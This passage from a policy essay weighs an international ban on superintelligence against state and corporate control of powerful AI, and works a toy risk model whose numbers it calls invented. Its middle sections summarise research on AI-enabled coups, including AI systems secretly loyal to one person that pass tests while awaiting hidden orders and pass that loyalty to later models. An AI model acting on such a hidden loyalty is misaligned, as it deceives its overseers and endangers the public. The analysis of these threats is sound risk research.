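An expiry date on the ban itself would be risky because superintelligence could become legal if legislators deadlocked over renewal. Legislators could instead keep the ban and let only the enforcement powers expire unless renewed. The draft treaty has no expiry date. Its members would review it every three years, but no power would end if they failed to agree. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the American bill because he thinks a permanent ban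 imposed by one country alone goes too far. He has called for an AI agency since 2023 and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary.

Shared international control would make it harder for one government to rewrite the rules for its own benefit, since the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. It would do much less to protect citizens from their own government, because only governments can bring a dispute under the draft treaty. China would have little reason to defend an American blogger, and the United States might not endanger the treaty to defend a Chinese one.

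### An agency that harasses its critics

Imagine a country that complies fully with a universal ban. Its army has no secret project, and foreign inspectors have visited every large data centre and found nothing wrong. A computer scientist then publishes an article accusing the head of the enforcement agency of granting exceptions to political allies. The agency decides that her work is close to restricted research. Officials interview her repeatedly, demand her emails from her university and delay approval for a medical model that her colleagues want to train. They never charge her with a crime, but the university, worried about its other projects, does not renew her contract.

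She needs a deadline for decisions on training runs and a judge who can stop the interviews. Published figures might also show that the agency treats its critics' applications differently. A stricter rule against the army building superintelligence would not help her, because the army is not building it. Nor would more foreign inspectors, because they are looking for forbidden training runs.

Suppose the country adopts all these protections and the agency acts fairly. A later government then starts a secret superintelligence project at an air base. The agency still needs a warrant to search the scientist's home and must publish its figures every year, but neither requirement affects the project, because the defence ministry runs it and the agency has no authority over the base. To stop the project, the ban would have to bind the ministry, and inspectors would need access to the base.

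Protecting whistleblowers could help in both cases. The draft treaty already protects an engineer at the air base who reports hidden chips or forbidden training. It does not clearly protect an official who reveals that the agency is persecuting a critic, because the persecution may not violate the treaty or increase the risk of extinction. Governments could extend the protection to anyone who reports an abuse of enforcement powers without making the ban easier to break.

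## Whether state control is more dangerous than corporate control

Critics who fear a transfer of powerful AI to the state usually assume that government control would be worse than corporate control. To compare the two, suppose that researchers have learned to control superintelligence and that it does whatever its operator wants.

### Armies, police and courts

A government would start with an army, a police force, prisons and the power to tax. A company has none of these, and even the largest is small beside a major state. Rose Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, whereas the largest national economy earns about a quarter. A president who wanted to use superintelligence to stay in power would therefore need much less help from it than a chief executive who wanted to take power.

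Presidents today depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order or carry it out badly. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Its members got inside and voted against the decree within hours, which the Constitutional Court later credited partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to. Amodei has a commercial interest in keeping AI private, but in the same essay he asks for a law that would let the government block dangerous models.

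Governments and AI companies can also restrain each other. A government can regulate a company, prosecute it or break it up, and a company can refuse a government's demands and go to court, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. If the government owns the company, both restraints disappear and the public has to rely on whatever checks exist inside the state.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects officials to use government ownership of AI for political ends. It cites the government's golden share in US Steel, which the Trump administration has used to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, and the head of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of a war. If the government held a stake in AI companies, officials could put similar pressure on them over their models' answers. Both examples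 show political meddling, but they fall well short of a lasting seizure of power. The institute's preferred safeguard is a large number of competing models, which would also be missing if one company won the race to superintelligence.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that the Chinese government's renewed control of the economy leads to stagnation. Licences, credit and contracts go to politically reliable conglomerates, and anti-corruption campaigns have made loyalty a condition of survival. Frey doesn't discuss coups, but an organisation that promotes people for loyalty probably also has fewer people who would refuse to help their leader misuse a superintelligence. He is almost as critical of concentration among American companies, and he credits the US government's antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T with opening the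 way for the software industry. A government that owned the leading AI company would have little reason to bring such a case against it.

### Boards and shareholders

Scher and colleagues estimate that one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, but this is a judgement, since they don't examine who can give orders inside each company. Their estimate also allows for the company working with government agencies. The worry is still reasonable, because a democratic government answers to voters, a legislature and judges, while a company's managers answer mainly to a board and shareholders.

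Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei calling AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. His reasons are that the companies control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, whom they could try to brainwash.

*AGI and World Government* (2026) compares state and corporate control most directly. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of very rapid AI progress, and considers a case in which the first project to build AGI improves it so fast that nobody else can catch up. By default the AGI would obey whoever governs the project, so those people would in effect govern the world. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government has far more force, can monitor its work, and can take it over.

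But the note concludes that a government-led project would be more desirable. Corporate governance wasn't designed to handle political power and has hardly been tested for it. A chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with it, or ignore it once the system was strong enough. Even if the board kept control, the company's largest shareholders would be in charge of everyone else. Forethought holds these views weakly. It presents the note as work in progress and claims only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes state leadership more desirable than it would otherwise be.

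OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the employees had more power in practice, and they would lose it if AI could do their jobs. There is also a precedent for companies governing. The English East India Company ruled much of India for about a century, with an army at one time about twice the size of Britain's. It ruled badly enough that Parliament repeatedly intervened, and the British state took over completely in 1858. This fits Forethought's expectation that a government would eventually step in, though in this case it took a very long time.

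In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the US government develop its own AI models, with public input and political oversight, because the large technology companies have repeatedly shown that they don't deserve trust. They concede that the government isn't perfectly transparent, doesn't always keep data secure and doesn't always reflect the public's interests. Their argument supports public AI much better than it supports a state monopoly, because their plan would add a public developer and leave the private ones in business. The plan also concerns ordinary language models, which a government could go on building under a ban on superintelligence.

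People also can't oversee a project they don't know about. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt died. A secret superintelligence project could leave voters and judges just as ignorant, and one to ten people might again be in control.

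Bostrom also disputes that a national project would be more representative than a company. An American government project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American, even if every American had an equal say. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The national project scores about 0.96, while worldwide ownership of shares scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so he would prefer companies in which people and governments everywhere could invest.

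The calculation is fair within its limits, but a share in the profits gives most investors very little control. In Bostrom's own example, some founders' shares can carry 1,000 votes each, though he would like votes to be widely spread too. The figures also show who has a stake only as long as the rules are followed, so they are of limited use to someone who fears that the person in charge will break them.

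### How a few people could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines that fear. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks like designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, a lower bar than superintelligence. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, mostly outside established democracies. Their leaders needed supporters, and Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove that need in three ways.

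First, AI could be made openly loyal to one person. A head of state could reasonably seem entitled to insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and a rushed deployment might leave it unclear what the system should do if an order is illegal. A president could also replace civil servants, including those who run elections, with loyal AI. A company's chief executive could replace engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, and an instruction to tamper with the next model may well be legal.

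Tampering leads to the second danger, secret loyalty. An AI system might pass every test and appear to serve the army that bought it while waiting for instructions from someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to arrange this, because they control how the models are made. Secretly loyal models inside the company could pass their loyalty on to the models they helped to build, and eventually to military systems. Researchers have already trained simple models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Forethought thought it would still be very difficult to train a leading model this way without anyone noticing.

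The third is exclusive access. If only a few people could use the most capable system, they could ask it to find weaknesses in the constitution, run a perfect election campaign or hack the army's robots. Executives might demand unrestricted access citing productivity, and presidents citing national security. Either could then hide how capable the system was.

Some of these routes to power require an army that is already automated. A plotter could exploit a flawed chain of command, activate secret loyalties built into the machines, or hack them. The plotter might not need to control every machine, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. But a company could also build its own force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a firm automates its research, earns trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly,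 the chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones and takes over the capital.

Forethought calls the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high" but does not attach a probability to it. It thinks the risk could be reduced to very low levels if work started immediately on countermeasures such as audits for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and a rule that no one person may control enough military AI to stage a coup. It names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the main dangers, without ranking governments against companies. A president is better placed to demand AI that is openly loyal to him, while a chief executive is better placed to build in a secret loyalty. The AI systems in question did not exist in 2025 and nobody has yet attempted such a coup, so these arguments rest mostly on how plausible each step is.

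### One project or several

Forethought is more definite about the number of projects, arguing that the risk of a coup is significantly higher if a single project builds all the most advanced AI. Nobody outside the project would know enough to audit its models for secret loyalties, and an audit by its own AI would be worthless if that AI was already disloyal. With several projects of similar ability, one developer's systems could monitor another's. A single project would also have less reason to share its best models, because it would have no competitors. Any flaw in those models would affect the whole government and army at once.

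Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs this against the advantages of merging the American and allied projects. It reaches a fairly confident conclusion on only two effects:

- Western companies would race each other less, though regulation might achieve some of this without a merger.
- Power would become more concentrated. There is only one president, so a single project would work more closely with the government than any of several projects could.

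It is unclear how a single project would affect the race with China. Pooling computer chips might increase America's lead and give it time to slow down later, but China might respond by pooling its own. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would be easier to guard but more tempting to steal from.

Forethought's best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", but it describes the paper as a rough note and the conclusion as very uncertain. It adds that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good. Of the several ways it says it could be wrong, an important one here is that it may underestimate the chance of disaster from AI that does not share human aims, which it puts below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher should care more about slowing the race and less about who wins.

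Having more projects also creates more chances for something to go wrong. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of their system, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one of them did. More projects make it harder for one person to dominate everyone, but they also make the world less safe if a single loss of control could kill everyone.

Private ownership does not guarantee several projects. Rising costs could drive out all but the richest companies, and the first to automate its research might leave the others far behind. Governments could slow this down, for example by making the leader sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one, as Forethought suggests. A state project could also preserve some competition by doing only the first stage of training and letting several companies adapt and sell the result.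 Forethought thinks a government could abandon such arrangements more easily than companies could stop competing, because a company that stops competing goes out of business. It believes the difference between a good and a bad version of either system is bigger than the difference between one project and several.

A ban that applied only to companies would move development to the government and leave it with no domestic competitors. A critic who accepts Forethought's reasoning should find this worse than a state laboratory working alongside private ones, and possibly worse than a single private company, because the government could still regulate the company.

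### What kind of state

Governments face very different restraints. In a dictatorship, the courts and the legislature already do what the ruler wants, so almost the only people who can disobey are soldiers, police and officials, and AI could replace them. In a democracy, the courts and the legislature can also resist, but they could still fail. Forethought's analysis of coups applies to established democracies as well as autocracies.

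Private companies are also less independent of the state in some countries than in others. Schneier and Sanders describe China's largest technology companies as nominally private but widely understood to be extensions of the state. Frey says that firms without strong political connections, such as DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative but are vulnerable because the law protects them poorly. If a government can take whatever a company builds, it makes little difference to the public that the company was privately owned.

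Elections don't prove that voters are in charge either. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans keep voting and choose whichever candidate offers them the most money. They don't object when a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people get to read, because they are getting rich. Nobody stages a coup, and it would be hard to tell whether the companies had taken over the state or the reverse.

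*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) favors having several democracies develop AGI together over having one do it alone. It argues that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the typical member of a coalition is much less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. Each country would also fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards. The argument is good but depends on the voting rules. Forethought's own proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes to persuade it to join, enough to settle most questions but not the most important ones.

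Including every country in the coalition might not help. Forethought cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. These opinions are about domestic politics, so they are only indirect evidence of how a government would treat a superintelligence.

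### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple model shows how these considerations bear on a ban. Every number in it is invented, and the purpose is to see which assumptions change the answer. The expected loss is

Loss = (c + s)m + (1 − m)(c·h_c + s·h_s) + e

where

- c and s are the chances that a company or a state builds superintelligence first
- m is the chance that whoever builds it loses control
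- h_c and h_s are the chances that a system under a company's or a state's control leads to a lasting seizure of power
- e is the harm from enforcing a ban.

In the model, a loss of 1 means certain catastrophe, and a lasting seizure of power is as bad as loss of control. An e of 0.03 means enforcement does as much harm as a 3% chance of catastrophe.

Suppose that m is 0.2, h_c is 0.1 and h_s is 0.3, so the state is three times as dangerous a holder as a company. Suppose also that without a ban, c is 0.8, s is 0.1 and e is zero. The chance that somebody builds the system is then 0.9, and multiplying this by m gives 0.18. Seizure of power adds (1 − 0.2) × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3), or 0.088, which brings the total risk to 0.268.

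A universal ban that most parties keep might reduce c to 0.02 and leave s at 0.1, with an e of 0.03, which lowers the loss to 0.080. If a companies-only ban has the same c and e but raises s, the probability that the government builds superintelligence, to 0.7, the loss is 0.344, which is worse than with no ban.

On these numbers, the critics are therefore right that a companies-only ban is worse than none, but only if s, the government's chance of success, exceeds about 0.53. If shutting down the companies left the government so short of staff and good models that s was only 0.3, the loss would be 0.168, well below the loss with no ban.

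The two bans differ in this model only in the value of s. If governments broke a universal ban often enough to raise s above 0.53, it would also be worse than no ban, so wording the ban to cover governments would not be enough if nobody could verify that they complied.

The next table varies m and h_s and keeps everything else the same. Its last column gives the value of s above which a companies-only ban is worse than no ban.

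| m | h_s | No ban | Universal ban | Companies-only ban | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.268 | 0.080 | 0.344 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.066 | 0.267 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.505 | 0.106 | 0.496 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.821 | 0.141 | 0.699 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.252 | 0.064 | 0.232 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.292 | 0.104 | 0.512 | 0.38 |

Who holds the system matters less as loss of control becomes more likely. Moving one unit of probability from a company to a state adds (1 − m)(h_s − h_c) to the loss, which is 0.16 with the original numbers but only 0.02 when m, the probability of losing control, is 0.9. With m that high, even a ban that covers only companies is better than no ban, because it makes the system less likely to be built. People who expect to keep control should worry much more about a companies-only ban. When m is 0.05, such a ban is worse than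 no ban once the government's chance of success reaches 35%.

If states and companies are equally dangerous holders, as in the row where h_s is 0.1, a companies-only ban is slightly better than no ban. Doubling h_s from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the ban far worse. The objection to a transfer therefore holds only if a state would be a considerably worse holder and would probably succeed in building the system.

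The universal ban has the lowest loss in every row, partly because the calculation is based on the assumptions that the ban works and that enforcing it does little harm. With the original values, the ban would be worse than no ban only if enforcing it did more harm than a 22% chance of catastrophe. Even with Dean Ball's estimate of about a 0.01% chance of an AI takeover, the ban would reduce the loss from 0.110 to 0.062, because it would also prevent most seizures of power by companies. But with his estimate, it would take only about a third as much harm from enforcement to make the ban not worthwhile.

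### What the model leaves out

In the model, a company's system stays with the company, but Forethought expects the government to intervene. If there is an even chance that the state takes over a system that a company has built and can control, the effective value of h_c rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The loss without a ban is then 0.332, almost as high as the 0.345 under a companies-only ban. Critics who predict that governments will seize superintelligence should also apply that prediction to a world without a ban.

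States and companies may also differ in how well they keep control. A government with no domestic competitors might take more care, or it might be slower to admit a mistake. If the state's chance of losing control were 0.1 and the company's stayed at 0.2, a companies-only ban would score 0.295 and no ban 0.261, which is the same order with a smaller gap.

Loss of control and seizure of power can also happen together. Forethought considers it possible that a plotter could seize power using an AI system that only seemed obedient, then lose that power to the system. Many people would consider human extinction from loss of control worse than a dictatorship, which might end one day. Giving extinction more weight would make it less important whether companies or governments hold powerful AI, and would make a universal ban more attractive.

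The formula includes only the first builder, so it leaves out the number of projects and any chance that rivals could restrain the winner. It also leaves out the type of state. A single h_s of 0.3 covers both a coalition of democracies and a military dictatorship, which probably differ from each other more than the average state differs from the average company.

The biggest omission is the good that superintelligence might do. Suppose it brings a benefit B whenever its builder keeps control and nobody seizes power. With the original numbers, the chance of this outcome is about 63% without a ban and 7% under a universal ban. The ban lowers the expected loss by 0.188, so it is worthwhile only if B is less than about 0.34, or about a third of the loss from a catastrophe. If m is 0.5, the limit rises to about 1.1.

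That calculation assumes a permanent ban. If a conditional ban ended after researchers had learned to build the system safely, most of the benefits would still arrive, but later and probably with less risk. They would come too late for people who died before then of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured.
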